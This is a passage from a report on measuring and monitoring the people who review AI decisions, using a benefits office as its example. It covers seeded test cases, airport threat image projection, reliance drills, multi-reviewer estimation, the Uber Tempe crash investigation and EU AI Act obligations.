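Song and Zheng's results on CERT appear to show that combining several sources of data greatly improves detection. Their system uses the text of messages, their emotional tone, the order of a person's actions, and the network of people and files each person deals with. Detectors that used only one of these sources found 78% to 84% of malicious activities and wrongly flagged 20% to 73% of normal ones, while the combined system found 97% and wrongly flagged 5%. Part of that gain probably comes from the large language model that the researchers trained to combine the sources. When they removed the text and kept the other three sources, the system found 69% and wrongly flagged 36%,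 which is worse than a detector that used only the order of actions.

Requiring several signals also delays detection and misses some failures. In Kausar and colleagues' simulation, one version of the system caught all eight malicious people in every run but confirmed an average of 49.3 false alerts. The next version required at least two types of evidence, compared people with others in the same role and ignored routine events. False alerts fell to 0.2 per run, but the system caught 84% of the malicious people and the average delay rose from 16 to 53 steps. When an action is dangerous, the researchers recommend that organisations block it or ask the user to prove their identity again, without waiting for confirmation.

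Flynt found that requiring two signals before raising an alarm can make some people impossible to detect. One of the three people in his dataset carelessly leaves passwords in descriptions of code changes but otherwise behaves normally, so a system that waits for a second signal will never flag that person. Flynt concludes that the threshold has to differ between types of threat. A reviewer who approves everything after 25 seconds, at her usual desk and during her usual hours, could go undetected for the same reason.

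Multiplying likelihood ratios avoids this problem because one very strong signal can then trigger the alarm alone, while weak signals need support from others. The office needs to know how often each signal appears on normal days and how often it appears during real failures. Ordinary records give a fair estimate for normal days, but they contain few confirmed failures from which to estimate the second rate.

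## Testing overseers with cases whose answer is known

An office has few confirmed oversight failures to learn from, but it can create its own evidence with seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers placed among an overseer's real work. If the benefits office puts 40 wrong decisions into a reviewer's queue over a month and she overrides 30 of them, her estimated hit rate is 75%, which the office could not calculate from ordinary logs.

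### Why ordinary records lack the hit rate

The office can check an override afterwards by having somebody recheck the claim. Missed interventions are harder to find because they are hidden among thousands of approvals. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published research papers, had the same problem. The researchers could judge whether the tool's findings were correct by reading them, but to measure what share of all mistakes it found, they had to plant 90 mistakes in 15 papers.

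The override rate cannot fill this gap alone, because it also depends on needless overrides, but it becomes useful once seeded cases have supplied the hit rate. Suppose a reviewer overrides 3.96% of her real cases, the machine errs in 4%, and she catches 75% of the seeded errors. Then

rate of needless overrides = (3.96% − 4% × 75%) / 96% = 1%

If she had caught only 25% of the seeded errors, the result would have been about 3%, so the test distinguishes reviewers whose override rates are almost equal. The calculation also guards against judging reviewers by hit rate alone, since a reviewer who overrode everything would have a perfect hit rate.

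### A test from start to finish

Planted errors should be ones the machine could plausibly make and a competent reviewer could find. The best source is probably the office's own history, such as decisions that claimants successfully appealed. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) advise against mistakes that are too obvious or too trivial. Where nobody knows how serious a mistake has to be, they suggest using mistakes of varying seriousness. They also show that a language model can write the mistakes. GPT-4o Mini usually answers a question about a heart sound correctly, but when they instructed it to mislead the user, it named the wrong heart defect and gave an explanation. A model instructed to mislead may make different mistakes from one that is wrong by accident, so somebody should compare the two.

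Some of the errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. Every system missed the same seven errors, and in all seven he had deleted information. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that clinicians may also find omissions particularly hard to spot, since they have to notice what is absent. In the benefits office, a test case could be one where the machine has left out a claimant's second income.

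The office can insert an error by altering the machine's proposal on a real claim or by inventing a whole claim. A real claim with an altered proposal looks authentic, but somebody has to decide it properly afterwards. An invented claim delays nobody, and the office can check it in advance, but a reviewer might notice a false detail, such as a street that does not exist. Either kind should arrive through the usual queue, with an ordinary case number and at unpredictable times throughout the shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for aviation security, reports that performance in watching for rare targets often drops within 30 minutes. In one study of airport screeners with a high workload, it dropped after ten minutes.

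Approving a seeded case must have no effect outside the test. The software could mark the case in a field that reviewers cannot see and stop the payment at the last step. Hunter and colleagues add that some staff may need to be able to suspend tests in an emergency, and that some workplaces should never run them during real work. In nuclear command and control, for instance, they would test people only in a training environment, even though people may behave differently there.

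The software then records the reviewer's response. An override because of the planted error is a hit and an approval is a miss, but the office has to decide in advance how to count other responses. If she escalates the case, she keeps the error from taking effect, but she may have escalated it only because the claim was difficult. If she overrides it for an unrelated reason, she has not found the planted error.

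Finally, the office tells her the result. Immediate feedback helps her learn, but it also shows her what test cases look like. Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing, partly so that people do not conclude they should distrust everything the machine proposes.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners in this way. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. This happens with 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a projection. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, staff examine the bag further. The projected weapon exists only on the screen, so missing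 it puts nobody in danger.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, which 728 screeners took at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. They wanted to know how far a screener's hit rate reflects her ability and how far it reflects luck in the images she happened to get. Reliability, their measure of this, is the share of the variance in screeners' scores that comes from true differences between them. To estimate it, they randomly split each screener's tests into two halves, calculated a hit rate for each half, and measured how strongly the two rates were correlated across screeners. Longer tests are more reliable because luck averages out, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

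new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Here k is the length of the new test divided by the length of the old one. If 93 images give a reliability of 0.7, twice as many give 1.4/1.7, or 0.82. The formula matched the airport's data well.

| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Images per screener, first half-year | Images per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
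| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about an individual, at a minimum | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Decisions about an individual, preferably | 357 | 728 |

Screeners saw 345 images per half-year on average, and in the last half-year nobody saw the required 728. The requirement had doubled because average hit rates had risen so high that good screeners had little room to score above them. Screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the stored images. The researchers could not tell which, and they advise airports to replace easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. An earlier study, Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), found reliable scores for checked baggage but not for cabin baggage, and recommended a large image library and pooled data.

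A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at noticing badly edited images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of the images, and 34% showed a visible artefact, an unrealistic scenario or both. Buser and colleagues therefore compared TIP scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of catching the item, which would raise a 79% chance to roughly 85%.

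TIP scores therefore give some indication of how well a person finds real weapons. But screeners did better on TIP than on the covert tests, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that someone would find 90% of real weapons. The data come from one airport, and an earlier study that the researchers cite found a moderate correlation between TIP and covert test results in one data set and none in another. The airport also had no usable figures on how often each screener stopped a harmless bag, so a screener who stopped far too many bags would have looked excellent.

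In 2025, Buser and colleagues described TIP as widespread but did not say how many airports use it. National aviation security plans can include it, and the EU requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. The newest scores in the study are from 2019 and from machines without automatic detection of explosives, so results on current equipment may differ.

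### How many test cases the office needs

The airport figures are about telling screeners apart. An office that only wants to know whether one reviewer has become much worse can manage with fewer tests. Suppose her hit rate has been 80% and the office wants to detect a fall to 60%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of wrong cases she has to face is about

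n = ((1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6))² ≈ 29

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The office would raise an alarm if she caught 19 or fewer of the 29. A reviewer who still catches 80% would trigger the alarm 5% of the time, and one who has dropped to 60% would trigger it 79% of the time.

Detecting smaller changes takes many more cases, about 109 for a fall from 80% to 70%. The formula also assumes that the office knows the original 80% exactly. If the office has to estimate that figure from an earlier round of tests, each round needs about 64 cases to detect a fall from 80% to 60%.

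| Source of the wrong cases | Wrong cases per day | Working days to reach 29 |
|---|---|---|
| The machine errs in 4% of decisions | 8 | 4 |
| The machine errs once in 1,000 decisions | 0.2 | 145 |
| The office seeds two errors a day | 2 | 15 |

Seeding makes the biggest difference when the machine is accurate, because natural errors are then rare. With a 4% error rate, natural errors arrive quickly, but an auditor would still have to check about 725 decisions to find 29 of them, which would take 29 hours at the reviewer's own pace. If the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, the office has to wait 145 working days and audit 29,000 decisions to find the same number.

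The 5% risk of a false alarm grows if the office repeats the test. With monthly tests, a reviewer whose hit rate never changes has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The office could instead enter the results in a cumulative-sum chart and set the threshold for the false-alarm rate it can accept over the year.

### Rare errors, and how testing changes behaviour

An accurate machine also makes the reviewer's task harder, because its errors are rare and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Airports use TIP partly to counteract it, since real bombs almost never appear. Buser and colleagues cite several experiments on the effect, but these involve visual search, so it may be weaker or stronger for someone who reads benefits files.

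Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters tested how people's work changes when the AI assisting them improves. The HBS AI Institute concludes from it that the combined performance of people and AI may not rise in step with the AI's accuracy. A more accurate machine can still be the better choice. If the machine's errors fell from 40 to 1 per 1,000 decisions, and the share of them the reviewer caught fell from 75% to 50%, the errors she missed would fall from 20 to 1 per 2,000 decisions.

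Seeding makes errors more common. If a reviewer checks 200 decisions a day, the machine makes one error in 1,000, and the office adds two errors a day, she faces 2.2 wrong decisions a day instead of 0.2. Her score therefore probably overstates how well she catches errors when the office isn't seeding. This is acceptable if the office seeds all year, because the test conditions are her normal conditions. If it seeds for only two weeks a year, the score describes her work in those two weeks, when errors are unusually common.

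The change may even be welcome. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, recommends varied and seeded exposure so that people keep exercising their vigilance. It cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that people became vigilant again when the automation's reliability varied.

It is hard to say how strongly people would respond. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) studied an AI model that checked figures from company accounts. The model's instructions gave the time needed to look up one line (3 minutes), the time lost to a missed error (10 hours), and how common errors were. The model checked more as the stated error rate rose, though not in the way the paper's theory predicted. According to the paper, the test is not direct evidence about people.

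Reviewers who learn to recognise seeded cases are a more serious problem, because they can pass the test without doing the job. Suppose a reviewer recognises half of the seeded cases by their appearance and catches 40% of the rest. She scores 70%, although she catches only 40% of real errors. Hunter and colleagues also warn that people may over-correct and reject good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. Over-correction would at least show up as needless overrides.

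### Reliance drills

The reliance drill that Hunter and colleagues propose extends seeding to any work in which people receive advice from AI. They compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. An organisation deliberately makes the AI worse and observes whether the user follows its advice. They call a person over-reliant if she tries to follow AI advice on a problem that she would have solved better alone, so not every missed error counts. A reviewer who approves a miscalculated benefit is over-reliant if she could have done the sum correctly herself, but if she would have made the same mistake, she lacks skill. The drill can only distinguish over-reliance from lack of skill if she would not have made the planted mistake herself.

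In a hypothetical medical example, doctors use an AI assistant to draft replies to patients' emails, and they can edit a draft or send it as it is. In about one email in 1,000, the assistant inserts a small but medically important mistake. If the doctor tries to send the email without correcting it, the system blocks it and flags her as possibly over-reliant on the assistant. The delay matters little because most such emails are not urgent, and doctors could suspend the tests for urgent ones. A doctor who misses the mistake hears about it at once, and if many doctors miss such mistakes, officials could consider a training course.

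Testing one email in 1,000 is cautious, but it produces very little information about each doctor. A doctor who answers 50 emails a day would face one test every 20 working days, so 29 tests would take 580 working days. A hospital with 100 such doctors would collect 29 results in six working days, so at this rate the drill is better suited to measuring a hospital than an individual doctor.

Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer exam questions without AI, with AI, or with AI that gives one or two deliberately wrong answers followed by feedback. Their proposal contains no results, and no organisation appears to have since published the results of a reliance drill in its everyday work.

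The closest evidence comes from simulations. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors, yet 75% considered the drafts safe. More than a fifth of these drafts were faulty, so if the low-prevalence effect applies to reading, doctors might miss an even larger share of errors when only one draft in 1,000 is faulty. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command was also a seeded test, but it used paid testers in a test environment.

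### A proposal for reviewers of financial agents

In September 2026, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues from the non-profit MLCommons and several other organisations proposed seeded tests for people who approve the actions of AI agents in finance. Their paper, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sorts agents into tiers by how much they do on their own. In tier T2, a person approves every material action. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If a bank has configured its loan agent to wait for approval before every entry, but the approval log shows that people accept everything by reflex, the paper would classify the agent as T3.

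The evidence for T2 would include approval times, edits, rejections and "habituation testing", in which the bank would occasionally inject a harmless but materially wrong proposal and intercept it before it takes effect. For example, the loan agent might propose to record an applicant's monthly income as her yearly income. The share of these proposals that reviewers catch would help show whether their approval is a real control. A low share would count against the bank's description of its system as well as against the reviewers.

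The proposal is a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues credit the testing idea to an MLCommons discussion paper from May 2026. They have not settled which results should count as substantive approval, or whether the tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. They also acknowledge that institutions have an incentive to seek a favourable classification. A bank that writes its own test errors could make them easy to catch, so it would be better for an outside assessor to write them.

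### Having several people review the same cases

An office can also estimate hit rates without planting test cases, by giving the same cases to several people. Suppose three reviewers separately check the same 1,250 machine decisions, of which 50 are wrong. Assume that each catches 80% of the errors, that their misses are unrelated, and that nobody overrides a right decision. Each reviewer overrides 40 cases, and any two have 32 in common. The office does not know there were 50 errors, but it can see that one reviewer caught 32 of the 40 that another caught, or 80%, which is her true hit rate.

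Real reviewers also make needless overrides, so an override doesn't prove that the machine was wrong. The Dawid–Skene method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, allows for this:

1. Give each case a provisional answer, such as the majority's verdict.
2. Use these answers to estimate each reviewer's hit rate and rate of needless overrides.
3. Use the estimated rates to recalculate the probability that each decision was wrong, so that accurate reviewers count for more.
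4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of verdicts on a case. The frequencies of these patterns give seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate seven unknowns (the machine's error rate and two rates for each reviewer). With two reviewers, there are only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so the office would need information from another source, such as an audit.

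The method assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose that in 25 of the 50 wrong decisions, the machine has misread a rule so plausibly that all three reviewers accept its reading. They still catch 80% of the other 25.

| | Misses are unrelated | Half of the errors mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 50 |
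| Overrides by each reviewer | 40 | 20 |
| Overrides that any two reviewers have in common | 32 | 16 |
| Wrong decisions, as estimated | 50 | 25 |
| Hit rate, as estimated | 80% | 80% |
| True hit rate | 80% | 40% |

The method counts the 25 misleading decisions as right because every reviewer approved them. The reviewers agree on the remaining errors as much as before, so the estimated hit rate is still 80%, twice the true figure. Adding a fourth reviewer who shared the misunderstanding would not change the estimate.

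Reviewers are likely to share mistakes of this kind when they all see the machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues describe shortcuts that people use to judge AI output, such as taking a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, and several reviewers could easily use the same one. In Litvak's experiment, the best AI system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and all the systems together caught 93. Pooling reviewers is therefore valuable, but comparing the systems would not have revealed the seven omissions they all missed, which Litvak knew about only because he had planted them.

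Seeded cases can expose a shared blind spot if the office thinks to plant the right error. To guard against errors nobody has thought of, the office can also have a reviewer decide the claim before she sees the machine's proposal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends this order because people who read a machine's output first tend to adopt its assumptions, and it cites an experiment in which such designs reduced over-reliance. The reviewer might still misread the rule, but not because of the machine's proposal.

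Double review takes a lot of time, however, and like an audit, it fails when errors are rare. If a second person reviews 20 of the reviewer's 200 daily cases, that takes 48 minutes a day. If the machine gets 4% of cases wrong, the sample would contain 29 wrong decisions after 36 working days. If the machine gets one in 1,000 wrong, collecting 29 would take 1,450 working days.

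## What happens after an alarm, and what monitoring does to overseers

An alarm shows only that an overseer's activity has crossed a limit, and many possible reasons have nothing to do with her. It makes sense to start with steps that place no burden on her and leave those that are hard to undo until last.

### Five steps, from the data to the account

Suppose the behaviour monitor flags the benefits reviewer because her overrides have fallen from ten a day to about five. The investigator first checks the data. A software update may have changed how the system logs overrides, an automatic rule may be approving simple claims under her name, or half a day's records may be missing.

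If the records are sound, the investigator looks for an innocent cause in the roster, the case mix, the machine's release dates and the figures for the reviewer's colleagues. The cause should fit both the date and the size of the change. A matching date isn't enough, because almost any fortnight contains something unusual. For example, a new version of the machine that makes 10% fewer errors doesn't explain why a reviewer's overrides have halved.

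The next step is to have a second reviewer recheck her recent decisions. On a normal day the first reviewer approves 190 decisions, of which two are wrong, or about 1%. If her hit rate had fallen from 75% to 25%, about 3% of her approvals would be wrong. In a random sample of 200 approvals, the second reviewer would expect to find six mistakes instead of two. The second reviewer would find five or more about 73% of the time if the hit rate had fallen, and about 6% of the time if it had not.

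These figures assume that the second reviewer catches every error, so the office should choose someone experienced and give her more than the usual 2 minutes and 24 seconds per case. She should not know who reviewed the cases first or that anyone is under suspicion. This step is worth doing whatever caused the alarm, because the office can correct the wrong decisions she finds.

Somebody speaks to the overseer only after that. She may know things that no log contains, such as that the document viewer keeps crashing or that a manager has told the team to stop overriding. She should see the figures and be able to dispute them. Her direct manager should not be the one who speaks to her if there is any chance that the pressure comes from him.

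Restricting access comes last, and it can be partial. The office could require a second signature on her approvals before it considers suspending her account.

### When the order has to change

When the office suspects that an account has been stolen, it needs to act quickly, because a thief could redirect payments within the hour and the steps above take days. It should immediately hold the payments and demand fresh proof of identity, then telephone the overseer on a number it already has, since an email to her work account might reach the thief.

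Immediate responses to an alarm have to be mild, because fewer than 1% of alarms for suspected account compromise may be true. In the earlier example of 500 overseers, the monitor raised about 1,260 of these alarms a year. A two-minute identity check after each would take 42 hours of staff time a year, while a half-day suspension after each would take about 5,000.

Suspected inattention is less urgent. In the earlier example it lets about four extra errors through each day, and the office can usually correct a benefit payment later. Suspending the reviewer could make things worse, because it would add to her colleagues' workload, and a heavier workload is one of the reasons people stop checking. If she belongs to a team of ten, each of the other nine would have about 222 cases a day instead of 200.

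A lighter load or a change of task deals with that cause directly. EU aviation-security rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of looking at X-ray images at a time, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. Airport research supports the idea that attention falls over such periods, but it is less clear how much rotation would restore the hit rate of someone who reads files.

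| Suspected problem | First measure | When to speak to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | Hold payments and check identity | Immediately, by telephone |
| Bribery or threats | Preserve the records and quietly recheck the affected payments | After securing the evidence, and away from her manager |
| Inattention | Recheck a sample of approvals | Before any restriction, starting with her workload |
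| Missing skill | Recheck a sample of approvals | Early, to plan training |

### The camera in the Uber test car

Uber recorded its overseers' attention much more directly than a benefits office does, but it hardly used the recordings. The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 had a camera pointed at the safety driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the footage to reconstruct the trip, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the driver spent nearly a third of it looking down to where she had put her phone.

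Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. About six seconds before the impact, she looked down again for five seconds. She began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Her other records looked good. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, nobody had reprimanded her, and Uber had rewarded her for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017. Near the start of the final trip, the driving system warned her that it was disengaging. She took control within three seconds, recorded the event on the car's tablet and switched the system back on ten seconds later. For the remaining 19 minutes, the tablet required no input from her. A behaviour monitor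 that relied on reaction times and interventions would have rated her highly.

Uber's self-driving division told the NTSB that managers checked the videos at random, but it could not document how often. The checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Nine lost their jobs and nine received remedial training, although company policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle.

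The company kept records only of checks that found an infraction, so the 18 could be a large or a small share of the drivers it checked. No colleague had reported the driver in Tempe, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched her videos before the crash.

A supervisor might have needed to watch only a few minutes of footage. If that last trip was typical of her driving, checking ten random moments from it would have given the supervisor roughly a 98% chance of seeing her eyes down at least once. One such moment would have been weak evidence, because drivers also had to look at the tablet, but it would have been a reason to watch the surrounding footage. It is not known whether her earlier trips were similar.

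The case also shows why reviewers should check the data before they talk to the overseer. The driver told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's log showed no activity at that time, and records from her streaming account showed a television show playing throughout the trip. Without those records, her explanation would have been hard to test.

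About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB regards the second person as a backup who might have spotted the danger and a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. A colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed a television show playing sooner than a monitoring system based on a statistical baseline would have detected it.

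After the crash, Uber brought back the second person. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. The old policy had allowed ten hours of driving. Uber also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. Uber described the system as a coaching tool. The NTSB concluded that the second person and the live monitoring begin to address the failings in supervision. By the time of its report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour, so there was little chance to see how well the changes worked in ordinary traffic.

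### How overseers may respond to being measured

Overseers who know what the office measures can change the measure without changing the work behind it.

General research on workplace monitoring gives little reason to expect that monitoring overseers will improve their performance. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a weak correlation with higher stress (0.11). These are averages over many jobs and kinds of monitoring, so they don't show how monitoring affects an overseer's decisions.

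Overseers may avoid justified overrides if the office questions people whose override rate is unusually high. Agreeing with the machine becomes the safe choice, because an overseer is clearly responsible for a wrong override but a wrong approval looks like the machine's mistake.

A study of legal liability suggests that outsiders may reinforce this. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors in invented malpractice cases. Participants were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted an AI system's advice to give standard care than towards one who rejected it. A doctor who rejected advice to give unusual care received no similar leniency. This gives doctors an incentive to agree with the system, but the study did not observe doctors at work or involve a behaviour monitor.

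Accountability can also make people more careful. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance showed less automation bias. The effect therefore seems to depend on what overseers have to answer for. Having to justify her accuracy gives a reviewer a reason to read the file, but if she has to justify her override count, she may just adjust how often she overrides. No published experiment appears to have measured how monitoring people's override rates affects the number of justified overrides they make.

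An office that worries about rubber-stamping might cause unnecessary overrides by setting a minimum override rate. Suppose it expects every reviewer to override at least 4% of decisions. A reviewer has overridden 25 of 1,000 decisions, 20 of them correctly, and has missed another 20 errors. To reach 40 overrides, she reverses 15 of her 975 approvals at random. On average, this catches 0.3 of an error and undoes more than 14 correct decisions.

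Her override rate now equals the machine's error rate, so she scores better even though claimants are worse off. There seems to be no direct evidence on override quotas. The closest parallel is probably Robodebt, although its targets rewarded speed rather than disagreement with the machine.

If the office forbids approvals within 20 seconds, overseers can wait before clicking. People fake activity in other office jobs. In June 2024, Bloomberg reported that the US bank Wells Fargo had dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. The number of overseers who do anything similar is unknown, and a study to estimate it would have to measure their attention separately from their decision times.

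An office can look for signs of waiting in its own records. If many approvals used to take between 5 and 19 seconds, and after the rule comes in they bunch between 20 and 25, some reviewers are probably just letting time pass. The bunching alone doesn't prove it, because reviewers might be using the few extra seconds to read a short file. Seeded cases can help distinguish the two, since a reviewer who is reading more should catch more errors.

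The hit rate on seeded cases is harder to fake than a decision time or a number of overrides, provided that reviewers can't recognise those cases and the office also counts needless overrides. This makes it a better basis for judging reviewers. Decision times are still useful for deciding where to look, but they quickly stop being useful once the office rewards or penalises reviewers for them.

### Who should answer for failed oversight

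Monitoring individual overseers assumes that it makes sense to look for the problem in individuals, which Ben Green disputes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 policies, he argues that people are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The policies nevertheless make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, and they let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility by blaming the overseer.

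Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this shift of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which she had limited control, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the agency to do it.

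A behaviour monitor could shift more of the blame onto the overseer, because it collects detailed evidence about her and much less about the people who set her workload. In the Uber case, supervisors rarely watched the footage before the crash, but it later became important evidence that the driver had been distracted. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

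Elish's idea fits that crash only partly. The driver had a working steering wheel and brake, a clear view, and enough time to react had she been watching, so her control was real. But Uber had designed its software not to brake in an emergency if braking could only soften a collision, and relied on the driver to act instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance system during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, automatic braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors.

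The reply to Green and Elish is that an organisation cannot show that its oversight works without measuring it. If a benefits office never tests its reviewers, a claimant has only the office's word that anyone would notice an error. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which requires evidence about what overseers catch. They also count the risks that human interventions introduce, which for the benefits office means needless overrides.

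Green accepts much of this reply in his own proposal. He wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the task and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve that case. The disagreement is therefore more about whom the results should count against than about whether to measure.

The results can help to show whether the problem lies with a reviewer or with the job. If the office's ten reviewers catch an average of 40% of seeded errors, the most likely cause is the workload, the training or the software, and disciplining the reviewers will not fix it. If nine of them catch about 75% and one catches 25% with a similar workload, it is reasonable to ask what is different about her. An office that uses its monitor only to look for problems with individuals will blame them for the effects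 of a badly designed job.

### What the AI Act demands of overseers and their employers

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) divides duties between the provider that develops a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. The machine in the benefits office would be high-risk because Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits.

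Article 14 is about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies in its operation
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
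- stop it safely

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits office, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The office must also monitor how the machine operates and keep any of the machine's automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

Neither article sets a minimum hit rate or expressly requires the deployer to test whether its overseers catch errors. An office could appoint trained people with full authority and never find out whether they read the files. The wording still gives some support to Green's critics of individual blame, because it requires both the provider and the employer to make it possible for the overseer to do the job well.

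These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including benefits and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

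Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. It also treats general monitoring of stress levels at work as prohibited, and does not accept protection against theft or fraud as a safety reason.

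The ban rules out an obvious way of looking for coercion. The benefits office could not use AI to infer from a reviewer's voice or typing that she was afraid, even if somebody might be threatening her to get claims approved. The Act's recitals classify fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, so the ban does not cover a system that detects a tired driver, although the system must still comply with data-protection law.

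### When the behaviour monitor is itself high-risk

Point 4 of Annex III covers AI systems that employers use to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. A behaviour monitor that assesses whether reviewers are checking their cases fits that description closely.

The monitoring tool has to be an AI system in the Act's sense, however, meaning it infers from its input how to produce its output. The recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so a simple alarm for approvals made in under 20 seconds would probably not qualify. The Commission's guidelines on the definition also exclude some very basic statistical predictions, which may rule out a baseline that uses only a mean and standard deviation. A neural network that learns each reviewer's habits would be an AI system.

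Article 6 contains an exemption that seems at first to fit behaviour monitors. It can apply to a system that detects deviations from earlier decision-making patterns, if the system isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. One example in the recitals is software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern.

But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Comparing a named reviewer with her own baseline to judge her work comes very close to that definition. An AI monitor that does this would probably be classed as high-risk,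 while one that reports only figures for the whole office is more likely to avoid that category.

Software that looks only for stolen accounts is a less certain case, because its purpose is to establish who is using the account, which is not obviously an evaluation of a worker. The argument that it isn't one becomes much weaker if the office later uses the same alarms in a performance review.

Once the monitor is classed as high-risk, Articles 14 and 26 apply to it as well. The investigator who reads its alarms is then also an overseer, and needs the competence, training and authority to reject them. The employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the monitor. National laws and collective agreements may protect workers further.

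### Amazon's warehouse scanners

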